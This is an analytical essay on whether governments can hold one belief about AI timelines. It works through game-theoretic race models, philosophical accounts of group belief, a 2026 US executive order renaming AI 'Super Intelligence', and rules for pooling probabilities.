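# Whether a state can hold a single belief about AI timelines

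## What is an AI timeline, and why do models of AI rivalry give each state just one?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a given level of ability. Scholars of international relations care about timelines because the expected date affects how fast a state should build AI now, whether it should sign an agreement to slow down, and how much it should fear a rival that looks close. Their models of AI rivalry mostly concern the United States and China, and usually treat each as one decision-maker with one expectation. But real governments contain intelligence services, armed forces, economic ministries, legislators and a leader, who may have very different timelines.

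### Dates, probabilities and milestones

The stated level of ability is the timeline's milestone. F(t) is the probability that someone gives to the milestone arriving by date t. F cannot fall as t moves later, and it need not reach 100%, because the person may think that the milestone will never come. People who say "my timeline is 2032" usually mean that 2032 is their median, the date at which F reaches 50%. But two analysts can share a median of 2032 while one gives 5% to arrival by 2028 and the other gives 35%, and a defence planner may care far more about the 2028 probability.

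The shorthand also leaves out which milestone is meant, and several are in use. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American policy research institute RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economically or militarily important work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also mentions "transformative AI", which brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Historians might date that transition years later than the system that caused it.

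A system that meets the ASI definition would presumably meet the AGI definition too, so a consistent person cannot think ASI by 2030 is more likely than AGI by 2030. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and that in half of those cases ASI also arrives by then. Her probability for ASI by that date is 30%. A reader who saw only the two numbers might think they came from two analysts who disagreed.

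Published forecasts make this mistake easy to make. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a debate about how a race to AGI would affect peace between the great powers, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability, scale and scope within a decade or less, meaning by early 2036. Roussel and colleagues note that no one is certain artificial superintelligence is possible.

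The two dated forecasts are up to nine years apart, but quite possibly none of that gap is disagreement. Brundage's milestone covers most work done at a computer and no other work, while Zweibelson's requires AI to surpass people. Someone who expected the first in 2027 and the second in 2034 could agree with both men. Neither forecast is a full timeline, since one is a date, the other is an outer limit, and neither includes a probability. The RAND collection also lacks a common milestone, because its editors did not ask contributors to use a particular definition of AGI and each supplied their own. Finding out how much of any gap is real disagreement requires asking everyone the same question, with one milestone and one deadline.

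### One state, one set of beliefs

Writers on AI rivalry slip easily from what people expect to what countries expect. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what happens if the United States or China "thinks" that the other is on the verge of superintelligence. Taken literally, this treats a state as one decision-maker with a single set of beliefs and preferences, which is known as the unitary-actor assumption. Philosophers of group belief study what else it could mean for a state to think something. Bargaining theory uses the assumption in a precise way, as an influential article on war shows.

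In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides know beforehand that war will bring them losses. Suppose two states dispute a territory that they can divide and whose total value is 1. If they fight, the stronger state wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side suffers losses worth 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the stronger state and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the weaker one. The stronger state prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and the weaker state prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves up to 0.7 for the stronger one. So any split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

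That interval is the bargaining range. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, so it does not depend on the balance of power. If the stronger state's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1.0 and be just as wide. The result assumes that the prize can be divided, that neither state enjoys gambling, and that both make the same estimate of who would win (if each side overrates its own chances by enough, the range disappears). Under these assumptions, the puzzle is why the two states do not agree on a split.

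Fearon thinks two answers hold up. One is that leaders have private information about their own forces and resolve, and they gain by exaggerating both. Talk alone therefore cannot settle who would win, and a state that guesses wrong and demands too much can end up in a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

The other is the commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer today can still fail if one side will later have reason to break it and no authority can enforce it. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to reopen the terms, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) traces such breakdowns to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. Timelines matter most for this problem. If very capable AI would shift power abruptly, the state that expects to lose power has a reason to act early, and how strong that reason is depends on how soon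 the state expects the shift and how confident it is.

All of this assumes two states that each have one estimate of the odds. Fearon acknowledges the assumption in a footnote on the article's opening page, where he says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject but that he avoids it because it is cumbersome. The same footnote sets aside wars that benefit leaders who do not suffer the harm themselves. Fearon calls such mechanisms very important empirically but does not explore them. He had a decent reason, since he wanted to know whether war could happen between states with no internal failings, and he could not find that out with a model that included such failings. The unitary state is therefore a device for isolating certain causes of war, and Fearon neither offers nor needs evidence that real governments are unitary.

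### Which beliefs the AI-race models give a state

Recent work on AI applies the device to a case where the expected date of a technology may decide the outcome. Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for an American race to ASI while granting its premises that states are rational, put their own survival first, and know that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In their example, the United States is on the brink of ASI and is 90% confident that it can control it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it rates as badly as losing control. Because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller, it builds. They reply that a race also risks war and the end of liberal democracy at home, and that once states count these dangers, each would rather hold back, provided it trusts the other to do so.

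The beliefs here concern control and the rival's behaviour, and Katzke and Futerman expressly leave timelines to ASI unresolved. Yet the 20% means little without a timeline, because a one-in-five chance that China builds ASI within two years calls for a different policy from a one-in-five chance within thirty. Katzke and Futerman consider divisions within the state once, when they warn that whoever controlled ASI (a company, a project leader, part of the security establishment) would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Their argument allows for differences in power between these groups, but not for differences in what they expect.

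In the moratorium paper by Roussel and colleagues, a preprint from May 2026, two states play a single round in which each races or pauses. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad uncontrolled ASI would be, and how uncertain the technology is (σ). Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with σ = 0.1, their formula makes pausing the best reply to a rival's pause once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At σ = 0.2, the threshold drops to about 0.76 times.

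Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about when ASI can be developed out of their equations, and arguably uncertainty about whether it can be, although they write that they account for both. The two states' chances of winning always sum to one, so one of them always gets ASI, at an unspecified date, and σ only adds uncertainty about which one. Roussel and colleagues list a version with a time dimension as future work.

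In their equations, the cost of losing control is an objective number. But to argue that states increasingly see this cost as high, they cite statements by AI researchers, polls of the American public, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. These are the opinions and acts of different people, and they don't justify reducing them to one number per state. To their credit, they acknowledge the problem. They write, "We treat nations themselves as rational actors", and mention that the two-party system and the four-year presidential cycle pull policy away from any long-term national calculation.

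The other arXiv paper from 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), is about how an agreement would end. Finke supposes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and asks what should trigger a relaxation of the cap. Finke suggests that one could model the most important nations as rational actors with quantifiable beliefs about AI's risks, its benefits and their chance of reaching some capability before the others, but settles for a qualitative version. In it, the signatories regard the risk as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains, and the United States leads China by about seven months. This version specifies which country is ahead but not when anyone expects a capability to arrive. The omission is curious because Finke recommends a fixed initial period, and a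 sensible length for it depends on how soon the signatories think dangerous systems could otherwise appear. Finke bases the belief about risk partly on a statement to that effect signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, which again infers states' beliefs from those of individuals.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper from June, models the United States and China as two players. In the simplest version, they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow AGI breakthroughs, then repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes matters worse. Finally, Root adds the cumulative risks of misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend), which could create conditions for cooperation. The abstract describes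 what each state stands to gain or lose and does not name AGI's arrival date as a factor.

Of the five models, only the one by Abraham and colleagues explicitly includes timing. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. The country that gets AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If that gain exceeds c, both countries accelerate, even though both would do better by holding back. If c is larger, both can hold back, as long as each expects the other to do the same.

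With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The states race if accelerating costs 1, but restraint is possible if it costs 2.

In a second version the game repeats, and AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. Call it h. Until AGI arrives, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

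h/(1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

The timeline is h. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it is crude, since a constant h means that AGI is no more likely in a given year after a decade of progress than before it. Both countries also share the same h. Abraham and colleagues stipulate that all countries have the same information and "correspondingly" the same perceptions, and they leave differing perceptions for later work. The step from shared information to shared perceptions has a respectable basis in a theorem of Robert Aumann's, cited by Fearon, which holds that rational agents who start from the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly go on holding different estimates of the same event. The parts of a government may not start from the same prior beliefs.

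### A government with three estimates

Suppose three bodies in a government estimate the probability that AI able to do most cognitive work will arrive by the end of 2030. The intelligence service says 60%, the military 30% and the economic ministry 5%. All three use the same milestone and deadline, so the differences don't come from the wording of the question.

If the government uses the RAND model with one round per year from 2027 to 2030, the intelligence service's 60% chance over four years gives a yearly h of about 20.5%. The military's figure gives about 8.5%, and the ministry's about 1.3%. The payoffs are the same as above, with a cost of 1, and restraint is assumed to be slightly better than solitary acceleration in the interim, so that C − F = 0.1. The left side of the condition is then 0.154 on the intelligence service's estimate, 0.056 on the military's and 0.008 on the ministry's.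 Restraint collapses on the intelligence service's estimate but holds on the other two.

Short timelines do not always favour racing. If the cost rises to 2 and solitary acceleration brings slightly larger interim gains, so that C − F = −0.05, the left side becomes −0.103, −0.037 and −0.005. Restraint is then stable only on the intelligence service's estimate, which puts catastrophe near enough to outweigh those gains.

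With other payoffs, the disagreement would not matter. If the cost is 1 and C − F is 0.2, restraint holds on all three estimates, whichever body is right. The disagreement matters only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The model still allows only one h in those cases, so whoever picks the estimate more or less picks the policy.

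## In what sense can a state believe anything?

In the RAND model, a government with three estimates ends up with one because somebody picks it. Whether that estimate is the government's belief, or just the belief of whoever picked it, depends on what it takes for a group to believe something. People often attribute beliefs to groups without considering this. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, collects sentences from the internet that attribute beliefs to juries, markets, a mob and the Biden administration, and asks what would make them true.

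### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

"The state expects AI by 2030" can mean several things. The philosopher Christian List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, separates aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, and complains that ordinary speakers and social scientists confuse them. In the earlier example, a government's intelligence service, military and economic ministry put the chance of AI able to do most cognitive work by the end of 2030 at 60%, 30% and 5%. Here, "expects" means "thinks more likely than not".

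An aggregate attitude is a summary of the members' attitudes under some rule, such as a majority vote or an average. By majority vote, this state does not expect such AI by 2030, since only one of the three bodies does. The average of the three figures is about 32%, which gives the same answer. Giving experts more weight can reverse this result. Broncano-Berrocal describes a group in which an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one, so two experts outweigh eight colleagues who disagree. If the government treated its intelligence service as the expert, the service would have five points against the other bodies' two, and the state would expect AI by 2030. List holds that a group has no aggregate attitude apart from some rule for producing it. The result also depends on who counts as a member, since a poll of all civil servants or all voters might give a different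 answer. An aggregate attitude may also have no effect on the government, since an outside researcher could calculate it from interviews without anyone in the government hearing of it.

A common attitude is one that every member of a group holds, that every member believes the others hold, and so on. In this sense the state does not expect AI by 2030, because the military and the ministry don't. But all three bodies put the chance at 5% or more, so if they have openly exchanged estimates, the government has a common belief that the chance of AI by 2030 is at least 5%. It may lack even that belief if the intelligence service classifies its estimate and the ministry never sees it.

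List also describes groups whose members wrongly think they share an attitude. American students, for instance, tend to believe other students are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are, so it may persist even though many dislike it. Something similar could happen in a government where each senior official doubts the 2030 date but assumes the others are convinced and drafts papers accordingly. The government would behave much as if it expected AI by 2030, but it could stop within weeks if one official admitted she had never believed it, even without any news about AI.

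A corporate attitude is a belief or goal that an organisation holds as an agent in its own right. List deliberately defines an agent broadly, as a system that has beliefs about its environment, has goals, and can pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. The definition does not require consciousness, and List accepts that a thermostat might count as a trivial case. He names states as especially good candidates for agency. On this account, the sentence about 2030 is true if a forecast of arrival by 2030 plays the role in government that a belief plays in a person. Agencies would reach the forecast through recognised procedures, build plans on it, and revise it when the evidence changed. The state could hold this belief even if every official privately expected 2040.

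### Summaries, commitments and explanations

Summativists hold that a group's belief depends on the beliefs of its members, so a group cannot believe what none of them believes. The simplest version, that a group believes whatever most of its members believe, fits governments badly because most members of a government have no say in its positions. Broncano-Berrocal therefore discusses versions that count only the "operative" members, who have the authority to settle the group's view, or that give some members' beliefs more weight than others'.

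This amendment is sensible for AI timelines, since a customs officer's forecast shouldn't count as much as the national security adviser's. But it makes the state's belief depend on how authority is divided among offices. If authority over AI policy moved from one office to another, the state's median forecast could jump from 2040 to 2029 without anyone changing their mind.

Margaret Gilbert, the best-known critic of summativism, imagines a tribe in which each member believes that the north is the region of force and destruction, but hides the belief for fear of mockery. She thinks this would cast doubt on whether the tribe believes it. Broncano-Berrocal answers with a board of directors. Each director privately finds the chief executive obnoxious and thinks the others like him. A shareholder who learned this could still naturally say the board finds him obnoxious. Broncano-Berrocal concludes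 that intuitions about cases can't settle the dispute by themselves, which seems right.

Gilbert's own account defines group belief by joint commitment instead of shared belief. A group believes something when its members have openly committed themselves to upholding it as a body, and if a member then contradicts it in public, the others have grounds to rebuke her. If the ministers in a cabinet agree that the government's position is "not before 2035", the cabinet believes that, even if half of them privately expect 2029. The account explains why a minister who says "2029" in an interview has done something wrong and not merely revealed a personal opinion. It is less clear how far the account extends to a whole state, since the legislature and the intelligence analysts made no such commitment.

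Philip Pettit and Deborah Tollefsen judge whether a group has beliefs by looking at its conduct. They follow Daniel Dennett, who held that something is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. A person playing against a chess computer, for example, does better to assume that it wants to win than to study its circuits. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* rejects this approach for groups but describes how it works. An observer assumes that the group is rational, works out which beliefs and goals it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. On this view, a state expects AI by 2030 if that assumption makes the best sense of what the state does, for example if it rushes to build power stations for data centres and pays heavily to keep advanced chips from its rivals.

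A state's conduct rarely shows when it expects such AI, though. A state that restricts chip exports might expect it in 2030 and worry about it moderately, or expect it in 2045 and worry a great deal. Some ambiguity is perhaps compatible with Pettit's and Tollefsen's accounts, but not with a bargaining model that requires a yearly probability of arrival.

Moen points out that a group under a dictator is not an agent on this account, because its attitudes are just the dictator's. Similarly, if a president's personal timeline automatically became the government's, the government would have no timeline of its own. The unitary-actor assumption would then accurately describe who decides, but the actor would be the president rather than the state.

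### Are states persons?

Fearon could treat the state as a single actor without taking a view on any of this, but the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argues in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) that states really are intentional agents. He notes that scholars in his field routinely attribute beliefs, interests and rationality to states, and that many regard this as a useful fiction. He argues that states pursue aims for decades while officials come and go, and that an account that mentioned only the individuals would miss something about why the state acts as it does. He is more tentative about whether states are also organisms or have a consciousness of their own.

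The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, takes the opposing view. He calls talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of talking about the members. On his view, when we say that the working class is determined to resist a law, we mean that all or most workers are. This account works well for a class but less well for a cabinet whose official position no minister holds, because no member has the belief that the metaphor is supposed to describe. Quinton could reply that such a cabinet has a position but no belief, and it is hard to show that he would be wrong.

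Søren Overgaard and Alessandro Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* (2021), give a reason to think that groups have no beliefs of their own. They argue that something counts as a belief only if its owner is disposed to bring its content to mind in a conscious judgment. A sleeping woman believes that Paris is in France because she would judge it true if someone woke her and asked. Officials can make conscious judgments about AI, but nothing suggests that the state makes a separate one. So, unless group consciousness exists, the state has no belief of its own.

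One reply is that the relevant sort of consciousness is just the availability of information for reasoning and report, which a government has. A foreign ministry, for example, can state its position when asked. Overgaard and Salice respond that there may be no such availability without felt experience. That turns the dispute into one about the nature of consciousness in general, which is unlikely to be settled soon. Bargaining theory doesn't depend on the outcome. Fearon's reasoning needs a state that acts consistently on some estimate, and the calculations stay the same even if philosophers decide that the estimate is only belief-like.

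Moen's objection is more troubling, because it concerns whether groups act on sensible estimates at all. Groups may vote on the premises of a decision because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three officials vote on two premises: will AI able to do most cognitive work arrive by 2030, and could a crash programme to expand chip production finish in time? The government funds the programme if each gets a majority of yes votes. The defence official believes the answer to both is yes. The intelligence official believes the AI will arrive but the programme would finish too late. The treasury official believes the programme would finish in time but the AI will not arrive.

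If everyone votes honestly, both questions pass by two to one and the programme goes ahead. But the intelligence official thinks the programme would waste a fortune, so she votes no on the first question, whether such AI will arrive by 2030, although she believes it will. The government's official view is then that it will not, while two of the three officials believe it will. An outsider who treated the committee as a rational agent weighing evidence would have predicted the opposite, but one who looked at the officials' separate motives would have been right. Moen therefore thinks the talk of a group agent is redundant.

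Defenders of group agency can reply that once the committee has adopted its mistaken view, treating that view as the committee's belief predicts that no programme will follow. They can add that people also fool themselves when the truth is inconvenient, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Moen argues in response that an individual, unlike a committee, is not made up of several agents with separate aims. A better voting rule may also help. List notes that if members report numbers and the group takes the median, then under plausible assumptions nobody gains by misreporting.

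Still, AI timelines look like a bad case for those who argue that states can hold beliefs. An agency's budget and influence may depend heavily on the official date, so agencies are strongly tempted to shade their estimates, and few governments are likely to simply adopt the median estimate. Even if a government has a corporate timeline, an observer may learn more from it about the government's internal quarrels than about AI.

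### Belief, acceptance and the planning assumption

L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance, from *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), makes some of these puzzles easier. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when the matter comes up. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do in some context. Acceptance is a choice in a way that belief largely is not. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial while believing that he did it. Even someone who holds that only individuals have beliefs, a position that Broncano-Berrocal calls rejectionism, can allow that groups accept things.

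A planning assumption is a proposition that an organisation accepts as a basis for action. One example is the British "Ten Year Rule". In August 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to draw up their budgets on the assumption that the Empire would not fight a major war for the next ten years. In 1928 the government made the ten-year period restart every day, and it dropped the rule only in 1932. The rule shaped military spending for over a decade, but it did not require ministers to believe that the earliest possible date of a major war moved back by a day every day.

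The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that the finance ministry in the three-body government tells all departments to budget as if AI able to do most cognitive work will arrive in 2032. If each body's yearly probability is constant from 2027, as in the repeated RAND game, the median arrival date is about the start of 2030 for the intelligence service, late 2034 for the military and around 2081 for the economic ministry. None of them puts the chance of arrival during 2032 above 7%. Basing the whole budget on 2032 may still be sensible, even though no one in the government believes in that date, because it might fall just after the current spending plan ends, leave enough time to finish the power stations, or be the only date that all three were willing to sign.

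Even a sincere corporate belief may be too coarse for the models. List allows corporate attitudes to come either as a plain yes or no or in degrees, and organisations often settle on the former. Suppose that the state's view is a plain yes to arrival by the end of 2030, where yes means "more likely than not". Any probability from just above 50% to 100% is compatible with that. In the repeated game, with an acceleration cost of 1 and interim payoffs such that C − F = 0.2, mutual restraint is stable when

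0.6 × h/(1 − h) < 0.2,

which means a yearly chance h below 25%. Over the four years from 2027 to 2030, 25% a year adds up to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. A state whose yes stands for 55% can therefore hold back, and a state whose yes stands for 80% races. Both hold the same corporate belief.

An organisation can state how likely it thinks different outcomes are, as well as take an official position. In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show the probability it assigns to a range of outcomes. But the Bank had staff, a model and a regular routine for revising the forecast. A government without anything similar for AI may have an official position on a deadline but no probability distribution over dates.

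### Executive Order 14434

A recent American order is a good test because it appears to announce a state's belief about AI. In Executive Order 14434, issued on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their websites, reports, policy documents and official correspondence. In the first section, he declares that today's systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

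Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the phrase as an existing term of art. TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* includes the usual definition from Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Someone who read the order's first section literally, with that definition in mind, could conclude that the United States believes superintelligence has arrived or nearly has.

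Section 3 removes most of the grounds for this. For now, and except where the law provides otherwise, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the statute defines these as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That definition seems to include spam filters. Superintelligence in this sense has existed for decades, so an official who writes that it exists is not making a claim about whether machines outperform people.

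The accounts of group belief don't support the literal reading either. A summativist would look for officials, preferably powerful ones, who think that superintelligence in Dubé's sense is here. Trump's stated reasons concern the name. "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," he said in remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to TechCentral.ie, he also polled his followers on "super" against "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 respondents chose "super". A person could want the new name while thinking that machines smarter than people at everything are twenty years away. The order is no evidence of what other officials believe, because they have to use the term whatever they think. At least one legislator appears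 to disagree with the literal claim. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to ban artificial superintelligence permanently, which makes most sense if it does not exist yet.

There is no common belief, because officials who see one another writing "Super Intelligence" also know that they are all under orders to. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) recounts. That gives doubters a reason to keep quiet, and any officials who did begin to take the term literally could mistake their colleagues' silence for agreement.

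On Gilbert's account, the state comes closest to having a belief. Agency staff must now uphold a particular wording as a body, and those who depart from it can expect a rebuke. But Gilbert's joint commitments require the parties to show that they are willing, and here the president simply gave an instruction. More importantly, staff can commit to using a word without committing to the truth of any claim that contains it.

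An interpretationist would ask whether the supposed belief helps predict what the state does. If the US government believed that it was dealing with machines superior to people in virtually every domain, its defence and economic plans should be changing drastically. On the day of the order, Trump launched America.gov, a portal that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about government services, with passport renewals to follow. He also signed a set of voluntary commitments with the heads of six technology companies. Days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), which a government that thinks AI is important might do whether or not it believes superintelligence exists. The Hindustan Times explains the renaming more simply, as an attempt by the president to improve the image of an unpopular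 technology.

The best evidence on the other side is a White House fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, that says the new name conveys the "true capabilities" of the systems companies are now developing. One could treat this official assertion as a corporate belief that the old name no longer fits AI. But the assertion doesn't include a claim that the systems exceed human ability across the board. The order doesn't create a planning assumption either, since agencies don't have to budget or prepare as though superintelligence existed.

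This could change if "Super Intelligence" acquired its own definition. Trump gave his assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities described in the order's first section, and to advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact the definition. If it were demanding, the term would become something like a milestone, and officials who applied it to current systems would be making a real claim about what those systems can do. The draft was due on 28 November. By the end of that month no news report had come to light that Kratsios had submitted it, though he may have done so, since Arnold & Porter note that the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal. On the due date, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump attacked a Fox News host for saying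 "artificial" and announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory.

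## Can the estimates inside a government be combined into one?

A president who orders every agency to use the same two-word term for AI still cannot make their staff expect it on the same date. A government that wants a single timeline must therefore either adopt one agency's estimate or merge them all. Pooling, which merges estimates by a rule, gives every agency some influence on the result. But there are several reasonable rules, they give different answers, and each fails in some cases. Pooling is even harder when the agencies also want different things.

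### Linear and geometric pooling

The simplest rule is a weighted average, or linear pool. If P₁(A) to Pₙ(A) are the members' probabilities for an event A, the group's probability is

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The invented government's average of about 32% was a linear pool with equal weights. It merged the intelligence service's 60%, the military's 30% and the economic ministry's 5% for AI able to do most cognitive work by the end of 2030.

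A geometric pool multiplies the members' probabilities instead of adding them. It starts from a list of possible outcomes that covers every case without overlap, and gives each outcome s the probability

P(s) = k × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where k is the number that makes the results add up to 1. For three members with equal weights, this means taking the cube root of the product. The cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05 is 0.208. For the opposite outcome, no such AI by 2030, the cube root of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 is 0.643. Dividing 0.208 by the sum of the two gives about 24%.

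The geometric pool is lower because it works with ratios. The ministry's 5% means odds of 19 to 1 against, which is much further from even odds than the service's 3 to 2 in favour. If the ministry gave 0%, the geometric pool would fall to 0%, whatever the others thought. That would be right if the ministry had proof, but absurd if its officials were just stubborn. The linear pool would fall only to 30%.

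Another advantage of linear pooling is that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event (Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that has this property and also leaves the members' probabilities unchanged if they all agree. So an official who wants the linear pool for 2030 needs to ask each body only for its probability for that year.

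The geometric pool, by contrast, can change with the list of outcomes, so whoever drafts the questionnaire can affect the result. Suppose that each body's yearly probability of arrival stays constant, as in the repeated race game from RAND. The service then gives about 36% to arrival between 2031 and 2040 and 4% to later or never. The military gives 41% and 29%, and the ministry 11% and 84%. Pooling over three outcomes (by 2030, 2031 to 2040, and later or never) raises the geometric figure for 2030 from 24% to 31%, though no body has changed its estimate. The linear pool stays at 32% however the later years are divided.

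The drawback is that each body must have the same weight for every event, though it would be natural to rely mostly on the intelligence service for the next few years and mostly on the economic ministry for the long run. Dietrich and List warn that if the weights vary in this way, the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. For example, if the probability of arrival by 2030 came only from the intelligence service (60%), that of arrival in 2031–2040 only from the military (41%), and that of later or never only from the economic ministry (84%), the total would be 185%.

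### New evidence and private evidence

A pooling rule should still work when governments receive news. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result that all three bodies consider 2.5 times as likely if such AI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each body should multiply its odds by 2.5. The service moves from 60% to 79%, the military from 30% to 52% and the ministry from 5% to 12%. The linear pool of the new figures is 47%. But if the government had pooled first and then applied Bayes' rule to the pooled 32%, it would have reached 54%. So whether the state thinks such AI more likely than not by 2030 depends on whether its officials pooled their estimates before or after updating on the news.

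The two answers differ because the service had thought a result like this more likely than the ministry had. Updating the pooled estimate in effect gives the service extra weight for its better prediction, while pooling the updated estimates keeps the weights equal. The geometric pool is 45% in either order, since multiplying everyone's odds by 2.5 also multiplies their geometric mean by 2.5.

Differences of this size could decide policy. In the version of the race game with a payoff penalty of 1 for accelerating and C − F = 0.1, mutual restraint breaks down once the chance of arrival by 2030 passes about 46%. Both linear figures are above that, and the geometric one is just below it.

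These calculations assume that the bodies have seen the same evidence and judge it differently. If each has evidence that the others lack, any average can be badly wrong. Suppose all three started at 10% and each reached its present figure through its own, unrelated evidence. The service's evidence multiplied its odds by 13.5 and the military's by about 3.9, while the ministry's roughly halved them. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the original odds by all three factors and reach 73%, which is higher than any of the bodies' own figures.

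Dietrich and List therefore favour multiplying probabilities when information is private, and geometric averaging when everyone shares it. They think linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure, but not as a way of tracking the evidence. But the military's 30% may come mostly from the service's briefings, and multiplying would then count the same evidence twice.

Averaging estimates can mislead even when they all agree. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and estimate the chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so puts the chance of an even number at 10%. Any average of their estimates is also 10%. But an observer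 who hears both estimates and knows how the game works can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

Mongin notes that the problem goes away if the two people tell each other their estimates, because each can then work out what the other saw. Agencies that classify their estimates can't do this. Even agencies that share them need to know roughly what sort of evidence the others have.

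So no formula can turn 60%, 30% and 5% into the right answer without more information about where the numbers came from. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey for philosophers by Elkin and Pettigrew, also concludes that no rule suits every occasion. One alternative it discusses is to keep a range instead of a single number, which here would run from 5% to 60%. The range reflects the disagreement, but it includes the 46% threshold, so a government using the range would still not know whether to race.

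### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Officials might vote on yes-or-no questions instead of using probabilities. But they would then face the discursive dilemma, which can arise even when nobody votes tactically. Suppose the military now thinks such AI is likely by 2030. Suppose also that all three bodies want an immediate international agreement only if two things are true.

| | Such AI is likely by 2030 | The first to have it gains lasting military advantage | Seek an agreement now |
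|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military | Yes | No | No |
| Economic ministry | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each body in the table holds consistent views, but the majority views are inconsistent with each other. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes the possible responses. If the government votes on the two premises and derives its decision from them, it seeks an agreement that two of its three bodies oppose. If it votes only on the agreement, it rejects the agreement while officially accepting every reason for it.

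Or it can keep the vote against the agreement and reject a premise, for example by declaring that such AI is unlikely by 2030. The official timeline would then be a by-product of the decision about the agreement, as with the tactical vote in Moen's example.

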